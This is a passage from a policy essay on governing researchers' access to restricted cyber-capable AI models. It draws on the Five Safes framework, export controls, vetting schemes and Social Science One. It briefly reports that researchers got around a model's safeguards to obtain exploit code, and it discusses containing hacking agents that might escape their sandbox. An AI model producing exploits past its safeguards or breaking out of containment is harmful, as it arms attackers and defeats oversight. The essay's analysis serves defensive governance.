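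An oversight committee then made nine recommendations, which UK Biobank accepted. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the committee had struck the right balance and warned against treating every researcher as a risk.

### Offsetting one control with another

Green and Ritchie describe the five controls as "scales, not targets". An office can relax one if it tightens others, and they show how this might work for three versions of the same dataset:

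| Version | Project | People | Setting | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data on the internet | No control | No control | No control | No control | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Download under a licence | Some | Some | Some | No control | High: for example, little geographical detail |
| Use in a secure environment | High | High | High | High | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

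Anyone can download the open version, so all the protection has to be in the data. In the secure environment, the other four controls let researchers see much more detail. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, ask whether the project's purpose should come first. That order makes sense for security research too, since nobody can decide which abilities a researcher needs before knowing what she wants to test.

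Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) argue in *Not fit for Purpose* that the controls cannot make up for one another. They compare the framework to a house of cards, in which one failure can bring down the rest. A dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project and then do something else. If she works remotely, she can record her screen and extract the data from the images. Even in a locked room, she can memorise a few details. Most of the other controls therefore depend on correctly judging whether she is trustworthy, and even governments that spend heavily on vetting sometimes employ people who betray them.

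Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework sets no standard for "safe". An office can declare its data safe without using strong technical protection, such as differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to statistics to limit what they reveal about any one person. The office may also assess a project only once, even though the risk changes as other data becomes available.

Green and Ritchie reply that this attacks a straw man, because the framework never treated "safe" as an absolute standard. They agree that people can use the framework badly, but blame the implementation when that happens. Their example is a British public body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a label they consider meaningless. Ritchie has written about the framework since its early years, so he has some stake in its reputation.

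The reply deals with the complaint about the word "safe" better than with the "house of cards" objection. Green and Ritchie also insist that the controls depend on one another, for example because an IT system's protection may depend on how well its users are trained, but the two sides disagree about what follows. To illustrate why this dependence matters, suppose 1 in 100 approved researchers tries to take out something dangerous, the setting stops 90% of them, and the output checkers stop 90% of the rest. One researcher in 10,000 then succeeds. But someone able to beat the setting has probably also studied what the checkers look for. If the checkers stop only 20% of these people, one researcher in 1,250 succeeds, eight times as many.

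Honest mistakes are different because an economist who accidentally includes a table that could identify someone isn't trying to fool the checker, so a second control works almost as well as it would alone. Offsetting is a reasonable way to manage carelessness, but a host that expects a determined attacker needs each control to be strong by itself.

### The compression library under all five controls

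Each part of the framework has a counterpart in access to restricted cyber models:

| Element | At a statistical office | For a restricted cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Research in the public interest | A target the researcher may lawfully test |
| People | Accredited researcher | Researcher with proven skill and training in handling exploits |
| Settings | Secure room or monitored connection | Isolated machine that logs prompts and commands |
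| Data | Records without direct identifiers | Model with some abilities limited |
| Outputs | Staff check tables and charts | Staff check exploits before release |

Suppose a university agrees to host the researcher who found the flaw in the compression library. She names the library and the version she will test, and says she wants to give the maintainers proof. Since she is testing her own copy, the university only has to confirm that she won't touch anyone's live system and that the maintainers are willing to receive the exploit.

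For the check on people, the university could accept past vulnerability reports or a supervised exercise, followed by a short course on storing exploits and staying within scope. A statistics degree would be irrelevant. If she had no record, she could start with provisional status. The British rule that her supervisor must work for the same organisation would exclude her because she is independent, so the university would have to assign one of its own staff to supervise her.

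She would work on a virtual machine that contains the library and debugging tools and can connect only to the model. She could probably do this from home, because the library's code is public and she already knows about the flaw. If the same system held other people's unpatched flaws, the university would have good reason to require her to work in a secure room.

The model would help her write an exploit for this library but refuse to make it spread between machines or hide from antivirus software. OpenAI and Anthropic already vary their safeguards by access tier, and this approach would vary them by project. It's uncertain how reliably a model could keep to such a narrow limit, and an attacker could add the missing features later with another tool.

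When the exploit works, two reviewers run it on a clean machine to check that it only does something harmless, such as opening a calculator. They then send the encrypted exploit to the maintainers, and she takes away a recording and a written description.

The reviewers have to consider who will receive the exploit as well as what it does. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, compare the Five Safes with contextual integrity, a theory for judging transfers of information partly by their sender, recipient and terms. They find that each clears up some ambiguities in the other. Contextual integrity would suit this case well, since the same file is useful to the library's maintainers and dangerous on a public website.

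The university could also adjust the controls together. If the maintainers needed proof that day and nobody had time to check her background, she could work beside a member of staff and take nothing away. This would guard against carelessness, but a dishonest researcher would still leave knowing how the exploit works.

### Agents that act, urgent fixes and memorable flaws

A secure environment for statistics mainly has to stop people from taking data out, but one for a cyber model also has to contain the model, which may be better than the researcher at escaping. Unlike a dataset, a model working as an agent can run commands, write programs and look for ways round a restriction, as in Trail of Bits' virtual machine test and the Hugging Face break-in.

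Green and Ritchie report a debate about whether AI belongs under people, settings or outputs. They also cite a review which concluded that the existing framework could accommodate AI models, but that review dealt with confidential data, and the main worry there is that a model might reveal the data. The host of a hacking agent would do best to apply at least the people and settings headings. It could give the agent its own account with few permissions, as it would an untrusted employee, and build the environment to withstand an attack from inside.

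The host can't disconnect the environment completely either. ONS holds its datasets on its own systems, but a restricted model normally runs on the developer's servers, so at least one connection has to stay open. The host would need to make sure the agent could use that connection only to reach the model.

Delays are a bigger problem for security work than for most statistical research. CERT Polska worked out the username flaw in MikroTik's routers within an hour, but attackers were already using it, so a ten-week approval would have been useless. The host could accredit researchers in advance and pre-approve common kinds of project, such as testing one's own copy of open-source software on an isolated machine. Researchers would then only need to notify the host of each new target. Britain already accredits whole programmes of research as well as single projects, and its 0.63-day reviews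 suggest that simple cases can move quickly. The host would still need a reviewer on call to release the results.

Approvals also have to be reviewed when the model changes. Culnane and colleagues' criticism of assessing risk only once applies strongly here, because a developer can replace a model mid-project with one that is much better at attacking systems. The host should retest the environment before allowing the new version.

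A locked room protects most of a dataset even from a dishonest visitor, because nobody can memorise half a million health records. It protects an exploit less well, because the main idea may fit in a sentence that is easy to remember and repeat, such as that a username beginning with a hyphen could get past a MikroTik router's login. Someone told this would still have to turn it into a working attack, which an expert might do in a few hours and a beginner might not manage at all. Output checks therefore offer more protection against leaks to beginners than to experts.

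Flaws are easier to protect than personal records in one respect, because the host needs to keep them secret only for weeks or months. A flaw loses much of its value to attackers once most people have installed the patch, while a health record can embarrass someone for the rest of their life.

### Reviewers who can judge an exploit

Checking outputs takes a lot of skilled work, even for ordinary statistics. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a specialist task that few people outside data services fully understand. It recommends that two people check each result in turn, and that services hire outside experts for rare kinds of output. Culnane and colleagues call such checks "inherently unscalable".

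Much of the work is routine. For instance, a checker looks for a table cell that describes so few people that a reader could recognise one, and software can now do part of this. In an example from Green, Kendal and colleagues, staff clear 85% of results in a day and another 10% in three days, while the remaining 5% need new thinking and take an unpredictable time. Most exploits would probably belong with that 5%, because a reviewer has to read unfamiliar code, test it, and estimate how many machines it could affect and how soon their owners will install a patch.

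Suppose a host has 100 researchers who each submit ten exploits a year, and two reviewers spend three hours each on every exploit. That takes 6,000 hours a year, or four full-time reviewers at 1,500 hours each. If each reviewer costs $150,000 a year, review costs $600,000, or $6,000 per researcher. These numbers are illustrative, but $6,000 is far more than the $200 assumed earlier for a background check.

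The host could save money by checking only a random sample. Some secure data environments do this, though Green, Kendal and colleagues say nobody knows how well it works. They found good evidence that researchers make mistakes, which is a reason to keep checking everything from newcomers. For experienced researchers, the host could check every exploit that affects widely used software and sample the rest.

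### RUSI's taskforce on access to frontier models

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has set up a taskforce on a related problem. Its members include specialists from AI laboratories and from outside organisations that test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities or weaknesses. These evaluators may need deeper access than a customer gets.

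RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends common names for levels of access. An evaluator with black-box access sees only a model's answers, one with white-box access can examine its internal workings, and grey-box access is in between. The paper's matrix relates these levels to risks including theft of the developer's intellectual property, tampering with the model, and adversaries using it as a weapon.

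These access levels would be a poor guide to how much harm a security researcher could do. She needs only black-box access to get a working exploit, which could do a lot of harm, while an evaluator with white-box access to a weak model might do very little harm. The danger from the researcher depends more on which requests the model will answer and what she can take away.

RUSI's principles for managing access carry over much better. It wants developers and evaluators to share security standards, give people only the access they need, end that access after a fixed time, and report incidents so others can learn from them. It also warns against letting security concerns block important evaluations. A host could adopt these principles along with the Five Safes, which would add checks on a project's purpose and on exploits before release.

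### Who would run the settings, and who would pay

In Britain, public bodies and universities run the accredited environments, and most SafePods are at universities and research institutions. ONS runs its service in partnership with ADR UK. A similar arrangement for restricted models could use the same buildings but would need separate computers. ONS doesn't let researchers bring model files into its system, and the containment problem is different.

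A new platform could also turn out badly. ONS had planned to move researchers from its Secure Research Service to the newer Integrated Data Service. In July 2025 it announced that it would keep the old service indefinitely, and the new one stopped accepting applications for outside research, according to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025). Starting with a few universities that already have isolated security laboratories might be less risky than starting with a national system.

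The researcher with the compression library can't pay $6,000 a year, and the people who would benefit from a safer library are spread across the world. Governments could reasonably pay for the rooms and computers, as they do for statistics. AI developers could supply the model free and put money for reviewers into a central fund, which would pay a fixed fee for each review whether or not the exploit was released. Developers already give money to open-source security, but a host that took money directly from a developer might find it hard to criticise that developer's model or access rules.

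Someone other than the host should decide whether the environment is good enough. Britain's panel has an independent chair and places for at least six independent members, and it publishes its minutes and summaries of the applications it rejects. A similar panel could accredit hosts for OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers at once, so a researcher wouldn't have to repeat her training for each. The panel couldn't guarantee her access to a model, though. British data owners can still refuse a project, and AI developers would probably insist on the same right.

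She would also need a broader right of appeal than the British scheme offers. An appeal there succeeds only if the panel departed from its procedures or there was some other material irregularity in the assessment, so a researcher who thinks the panel simply misjudged her project has no remedy.

According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025), the panel's chair also acknowledged that accreditation of environments concentrates on security and capability, with no regular feedback on researchers' experience. The panel now plans to make environments report their turnaround times. Hosts of restricted models should have to do this from the start, with separate figures for urgent flaws. Otherwise, a host could pass every security inspection while its researchers waited until the exploit no longer mattered.

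## Whose vouching counts across borders

Britain's accreditation panel can approve an economist to use British records, but its approval does not entitle her to use another country's records. A sponsor for restricted cyber models would meet the same limit sooner, because the leading models belong to American companies and many of the researchers who want them live elsewhere. An institution has cross-border legitimacy when developers, governments and researchers outside its country accept its word.

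### Permission, recognition and fairness

Suppose a Brazilian university vouches for a researcher to Anthropic. She has legal permission if no law in Brazil or the United States stops Anthropic from giving her access. The university has technical recognition if Anthropic believes the university's staff can judge somebody who writes exploits. The arrangement has perceived fairness if people outside it, including applicants it turns away, think it treats countries and researchers even-handedly.

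An institution can have one of these without the others. A university in a country under sanctions may have excellent security specialists whom Anthropic can't lawfully rely on. A ministry in an allied country may face no legal obstacle but employ nobody who can read an exploit. Anthropic can recognize an institution's technical skill on its own, but only governments can grant legal permission, and they can withdraw it quickly.

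### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreigner anywhere in the world. His letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to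 that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the idea.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

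The letter did not explain the security concern. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

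Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as a set of US organisations. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

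By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's letter records that Anthropic had also committed to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on model release standards, and telling it about malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

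Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5, and ENISA got it only in September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, reportedly didn't get the newer version.

### Would a certificate of nationality have helped?

If a trusted institution had already confirmed which users fell outside the ban, Anthropic could have left the models on for them, which would have helped some Americans. Ninety minutes was too short to begin checking, so the certificates would have had to exist beforehand. That was feasible for Mythos 5, which had few partner organisations, but hardly feasible for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

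The order applied to "foreign persons", and the export rules don't count permanent residents of the United States as foreign. In a university laboratory with four American citizens, two permanent residents and four students on visas, checking passports would wrongly exclude the two permanent residents, while checking driving licences might let everybody in. To certify people correctly, the institution would also have had to check immigration papers, and check again whenever somebody's status changed.

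A certificate would only have identified the four students more precisely as people the ban excluded. It would also have required somebody to keep a record of researchers' nationalities and immigration status, which a government might later demand for other purposes. The certifier could reduce that danger by telling Anthropic only whether the ban covered each person, then deleting the papers. But it would have to trust that no official would later ask for proof.

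A reliable filter might also make such orders easier to issue and slower to lift. The June order cut off American businesses along with foreigners, and within days members of Congress were demanding an explanation. If most Americans had kept their access, fewer people in Washington would have complained on behalf of foreign researchers. ENISA received Mythos 5 about 11 weeks after the first American organisations got it back, which is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic and the EU had been arguing about the terms of ENISA's access since before the order.

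The government's exemption of 26 June let foreigners use Mythos 5 again if they worked for a listed organisation, whatever their nationality. This made an employer that could confirm their job more useful to them than an office that could certify their passport. But volunteers whom a listed foundation only sponsored would not have been its employees, so the exemption, as worded, would not have covered them. An intermediary that wants to protect foreign researchers from a future order should therefore ask the government to cover sponsored people by name or category.

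By contrast, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

### How incident response teams recognise each other

For decades, incident response teams have needed to trust strangers abroad. A team in Japan that discovers an attack on a Chilean bank has to know which Chilean team to call and whether that team will keep the details confidential.

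Anthropic accepts full membership in FIRST, an international forum founded in 1990, as evidence about a testing firm. FIRST has hundreds of member teams in more than 100 countries. Existing members must nominate a new team. One of them examines how the team works, including how it protects confidential information, and FIRST's board then decides whether to admit it. The nomination resembles vouching, but for a team instead of a person.

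Trusted Introducer does similar work, mainly in Europe, and recognises teams at three levels. A listed team has the support of teams already in the scheme. An accredited team has also documented its services, policies and contacts, and must keep that information up to date. For certification, an outside assessor measures the team against SIM3, a published maturity model with more than 40 criteria covering organisation, staff, tools and procedures. A developer could therefore learn more from certification than from a listing.

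FIRST and Trusted Introducer both give incident response teams technical recognition across borders without a treaty. However, they assess how well a team handles incidents, not whether it can vet a person. A developer could use either scheme to find candidates for sponsorship work, then inspect each candidate's vetting separately.

Nomination by existing members also favours teams that already know some of them. A new team in a poor country may never have met a member, or may not be able to afford the conferences where members meet. FIRST has a fellowship programme to help such teams take part, but it can support only some of them.

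Government decisions can still affect FIRST, even though it is non-governmental. It is a non-profit incorporated in the United States, and in 2019 it suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, after the US government restricted dealings with the company. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. A researcher who relied on a suspended team to vouch for her would have lost her referee because of her country.

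### Vetting researchers under the Digital Services Act

The European Union recognises individual researchers across national borders. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

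Suppose a researcher at a German university wants to study how Instagram recommends videos about dieting to teenagers:

1. She can apply through Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the Act. It makes an initial assessment of her affiliation, her independence from commercial interests, her funding, her data security, and whether the project needs the data.
2. The German authority sends its assessment to the Irish coordinator, because Instagram's owner, Meta, has its European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish authority makes the final decision and, if it approves her, sends Meta a formal request for the data.

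Meta then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The German assessment helps the Irish authority but doesn't bind it. She may also skip the first step and apply directly to the Irish authority.

Researchers have been able to use this procedure since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The authority normally has 80 working days to decide, so someone who applied on the first day might have waited until the second half of February 2026 even if the authority met its deadline, which would be far too long for urgent security work.

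The first major penalty over researchers' access came under a different part of Article 40, which covers public data and doesn't require this vetting. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The Commission can therefore use fines to enforce researchers' access under Article 40. No comparable law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to give anyone a restricted cyber model, so if the two-step procedure were copied for these models, either company could ignore even a well-founded recommendation.

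The procedure would also exclude the independent researcher with the compression library, since Article 40 requires affiliation with a research organisation. The two authorities can rely on each other partly because they apply the same law and answer to the same European court, whereas authorities in Brazil and the United States have no such law or court in common.

### One researcher, three designs

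Suppose the researcher with the compression library lives in a small country that isn't under American sanctions. No foreign government or developer trusts the country's incident response team, which has two employees and belongs to the interior ministry. She has no university post, but maintainers abroad know her work.

| Design | Who could vouch for her | Who decides which bodies count | Main obstacle |
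|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition between states | A neighbouring country's national team | Governments | Her own country has nothing to offer in exchange |
| International non-state accreditor | Any accredited sponsor, or the accreditor itself | The accreditor's board | Money, and the law where the accreditor is based |
| Developer's list of sponsors | A foundation or university on the list | Each developer | No duty to list anyone who knows her |

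Under mutual recognition, governments agree to accept each other's vetting. About 30 countries already accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Only some members may issue certificates, and since 2014 the general rule has limited recognition to fairly basic levels of testing. States might likewise accept foreign vetting for an access tier such as Defense Access and reserve the most dangerous tools for people they have checked themselves.

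The design helps her least, because she would need a neighbouring country's team to take her on. That team would need a mandate to vet foreigners, and its taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay. It might also only be able to check a criminal record in her country by asking the interior ministry she distrusts. But governments would be reluctant to override a recognition they had negotiated themselves, so her approval might be more secure once she had it.

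An international accreditor could serve her directly. It could ask maintainers in other countries about her work, give her a supervised test online, and interview her. At eight hours per applicant, the illustrative figure used earlier, vetting 1,000 people a year would take 8,000 hours, or between five and six full-time staff. At the earlier figure of $150,000 a year for each, that comes to about $800 per applicant. She probably couldn't pay that, but a fund supported by several developers and governments could. The accreditor would also need someone local, perhaps a notary or an embassy, to check her identity.

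The accreditor's weakness is that nobody elected it. If its board were all American and European, a researcher in Lagos might see little difference between the accreditor and a developer. Board seats for other regions and a published appeal procedure would help, but they would also slow some decisions, and a government that distrusted one board member might refuse to recognise the whole body.

The developer's own list could start soonest, since Anthropic or OpenAI would only need to write to ten foundations. She might have access within days if one of them knew her, but she would have nobody to complain to if none did. OpenAI might also accept her foundation while Anthropic didn't.

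Even when a developer keeps its own list of approved users, it may not choose them alone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another developer released its new models in June to a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government". Spencer Fane identifies the release as OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 and says it followed a government request.

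The accreditor looks best for this researcher, provided developers accept its decisions for at least their lower tiers. Developers could begin with their own short lists of sponsors and transfer those sponsors to the accreditor once it had staff. Mutual recognition would suit people who need the highest tier, where governments will insist on a say whatever the developer wants.

### When one government overrides every sponsor

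None of these designs would have preserved her access on 12 June. The order covered every foreign person in every country, so no sponsor, however careful, could have exempted her.

It remains unclear whether the US government had the legal power to do this. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, indicating that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that a user receives only answers, not the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). The government might reply that a foreign company can use large numbers of those answers to train a rival model. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer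 Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore produced no ruling against the government, which could try again.

The November rule on computing power suggests where the law may be heading. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule was meant to stop foreign companies from using restricted American chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It departs from the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing power is a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also removes an earlier control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule concerns chips and servers and doesn't govern who may use Mythos.

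According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. The US government thus uses a foreign company's checks without letting that company decide who gets access. A similar rule for cyber models could accept a foreign sponsor's files as evidence while keeping an American veto.

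Governments have serious reasons for wanting one. A model that finds unknown flaws and writes exploits would be valuable to a hostile military, and Mayer Brown thinks public evidence supports the concern about foreign military intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cites reports that the White House acted partly because unauthorised people had already gained access to restricted models. An intelligence agency may also know that a sponsor is a front but be unable to tell a developer how it knows. In countries such as China, where the law pushes researchers' findings towards the state, even an honest sponsor may be unable to protect what it learns.

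These reasons support a veto over particular people, sponsors and countries much better than they support the June order. The order relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but it also applied to a Canadian accountant. It treated both models alike, even though Mythos 5 was more dangerous to share because of its weaker safeguards, and the reported bypass concerned only Fable 5.

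On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence and the criteria for restoring access. Their letter also asked whether other public models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A government could do better than this and still keep its secrets by giving its reasons to a judge or inspector with a security clearance, and by letting vetted people keep their access during the review unless the threat concerned them.

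### Do the lists follow alliances?

OpenAI's published examples of government access suggest the same pattern. Besides ENISA and the French, German and Polish agencies, OpenAI names NATO's communications agency and the Ukrainian digital ministry. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in a month. The examples include no African, Asian or Latin American agencies, but OpenAI was writing about its work with NATO and Europe, so this doesn't show that it turned any away.

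Alliances also don't guarantee access. Britain is one of America's closest allies, but its AI institute didn't get access to the newer Mythos. The November rule bars chip designers headquartered in Israel from one of its two trusted categories because Israel isn't in the qualifying country groups. After the June order, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

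A developer may have good reasons to begin with allied countries, such as existing contracts, easier background checks and less risk of breaking export law. The resulting list of sponsors can come mostly from NATO countries even if no one intends it. Outsiders could more easily tell prudence from favouritism if the developer published how many sponsors applied from each region, how many it accepted, and how many it refused for legal reasons. A foundation in Nairobi would then know whether to improve its vetting and reapply or, if American law had blocked it, to complain to a government.

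## Who is still left out when institutions do the vouching

A developer could accept sponsors from every region and still turn away many people who would use a restricted model well. A scheme's reach is the share of capable, well-meaning researchers it admits. If 1,000 such researchers want a model and 300 get to use it, whether through their own accounts or in a university-hosted environment, the reach is 30%.

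Developers more often publish figures other than the number of people left out. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counts thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but that total doesn't show how many capable people OpenAI refused or how many never qualified to apply. OpenAI also held a meeting for utilities that together serve more than half of the US population. Customers may benefit if the utilities fix flaws, but the customers are not researchers with access.

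Nobody can measure reach exactly, because there is no register of people with good intentions. A developer could estimate it for people with a public record by picking 200 outside finders at random from the CVE list and asking whether they wanted access and whether they got it. That would miss capable people who have never been credited. High reach isn't enough by itself, because a scheme that admitted everybody would have a reach of 100% but would also admit every criminal who applied.

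### Five researchers

The table assumes that developers would accept sponsors for restricted models, which they don't yet do for individuals.

| Researcher | Who could admit them | What blocks the other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught, no employer | A bounty platform or foundation that knows her work | A university can't supervise or discipline her; a national team may never have heard of her |
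| Aged 17, with a record of valid reports | A bounty platform, if the developer waived its age limit | OpenAI's minimum age of 18 applies whoever the sponsor is |
| Maintainer outside any foundation | A foundation willing to look beyond its own projects | He has no bounty record and no university post |
| Doctoral student, no security group | Her university, with outside reviewers and a borrowed laboratory | Platforms and foundations have no record of her work |
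| Must stay pseudonymous | A foundation or platform that checks her documents and passes on only the pseudonym | A university knows her by her real name; she may fear the government behind a national team |

A bounty platform can confirm that a 17-year-old has submitted 40 valid reports, but an age limit of 18 would still exclude them. The limit is understandable, since minors in many countries can back out of a contract. A parent could sign instead, and the teenager could work only in a supervised environment. Waiting would be a poor alternative. If open models catch up within a year, as ENISA expects, someone who has just turned 17 would become eligible at about the time the restriction stopped mattering.

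The maintainer may do better without an intermediary. OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* offers six months of ChatGPT Pro to core maintainers who can change a project's code, and gives some of them the code-scanning tool Codex Security. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro*, projects that miss some of the criteria may still apply if they are important to other software, but OpenAI decides case by case who gets the security tool. It is easy to check whether someone has the right to change a project's code, but that right doesn't prove they are trustworthy, since Jia Tan, who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, had it too.

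The doctoral student could apply to OpenAI's researcher access programme, which offers up to $1,000 in credits. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and particularly welcomes them from people early in their careers with little money or institutional support. The programme covers only publicly available models, so it would help with her bills but wouldn't get her a restricted model.

A sponsor that hides a researcher's name from the developer would have to check her identity and also compare her real name with sanctions lists, because the developer couldn't. A developer might be more willing to rely on a large bounty platform for this, since it already handles payments, than on a small foundation.

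OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals may get access to Daybreak Red as an exception, but it gives individuals no way to apply. These exceptions are likely to go to people the company's staff already know. An intermediary with published criteria could open the same opportunity to self-taught researchers.

### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One in 2018 to give researchers Facebook data for studying how social media affects elections and democracy. An academic body chose the researchers, but Facebook kept control of what they received.

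Companies would not give any one researcher both full access to their information and freedom to publish without approval, so King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, divided these between two groups. Senior academics were to see whatever they needed inside Facebook, but they signed confidentiality agreements and gave up the right to publish freely from what they saw. These academics chose outside researchers, who would receive selected data and could publish without Facebook's permission.

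Eight charitable foundations paid for the research, so that Facebook's money would not influence it. If Facebook broke its agreement, the academics had to report the breach publicly. Facebook helped appoint the two co-chairs and agree on the general topic. It could also step in if a project would break the law, violate privacy or expose trade secrets.

Only institutions could submit proposals to Social Science One, on behalf of staff entitled to lead research. According to its *How Data Access Works*, graduate students could apply only together with one of these staff members. King and Persily wanted an institution to answer for each researcher, and they required it to sign the data agreement. Of the five researchers in the table, the doctoral student would have had the clearest route to access, but only if a professor applied with her.

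The scholars who were selected then had to wait for the data. King and Persily had expected this to take about two months. More than a year after the first call for proposals, the funders complained that the 83 scholars had only part of what Facebook had promised, which made some of the research impossible. In *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, Nelson (2019) announced that the funders recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the rest by 30 September. Her council, which organised the peer review, paused all reviews but promised to pay existing grants in full.

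Facebook missed the deadline. In December 2019, Social Science One's European advisory committee and the two co-chairs called the situation "untenable" and wrote that the funders had begun to withdraw. Researchers had so far received a reduced dataset, which the committee considered of extremely limited scientific value.

The main dataset arrived in February 2020, after twenty months. It covered 38 million web links, with statistical noise added to protect users' privacy. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily wrote that the greatest barrier had been Facebook's strict reading of European privacy law and of its settlement with an American regulator. They disagreed with that reading, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had been fined $5 billion over privacy. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that the technical work had also been harder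 than it expected.

In September 2021, Facebook announced that the American data it had given researchers was seriously flawed because it left out users with no detectable political leanings, about half of Facebook's users in the country. Researchers had been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran one of their studies on the corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note*. The estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. Their main finding was still that the dataset exaggerated the share of fake news on Facebook, but by about three times instead of four. The fault had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests a mistake rather than an attempt to flatter the company. Still, the advisory committee had asked in 2019 for outside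 auditors to verify such data, because researchers had to trust the company that supplied it.

According to King and Persily, Facebook kept its promise not to interfere in the choice of researchers. The academics controlled admissions but had little control over what data the researchers they admitted would get, or when. Their duty to report broken promises let them embarrass Facebook, and the funders could threaten to leave, but the data still came more than four months late.

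The communication scholar Michael Wagner made a similar point about a later study of the 2020 American election that outside academics conducted with Facebook's owner, Meta. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he discusses his conclusion that the research was trustworthy but its independence was "independence by permission".

A sponsor for restricted models could have the same problem. It might choose excellent people, but the developer could still keep the standard safeguards on its newest models, as OpenAI does for Blue users. A sponsorship agreement should therefore specify the models, the level of safeguards, the date access starts, and what the developer owes if it is late. The agreement should cover new models automatically unless the developer gives a reason to exclude them.

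The sponsor should also test what its researchers receive. If safeguards limit a model's answers, a researcher may conclude that faulty code is sound. Once a month, the sponsor could give the model ten programs with known flaws and check that it still finds them. A sudden drop in the number found would be a reason to question the developer. Similarly, an outside audit might have caught the missing Facebook users sooner.

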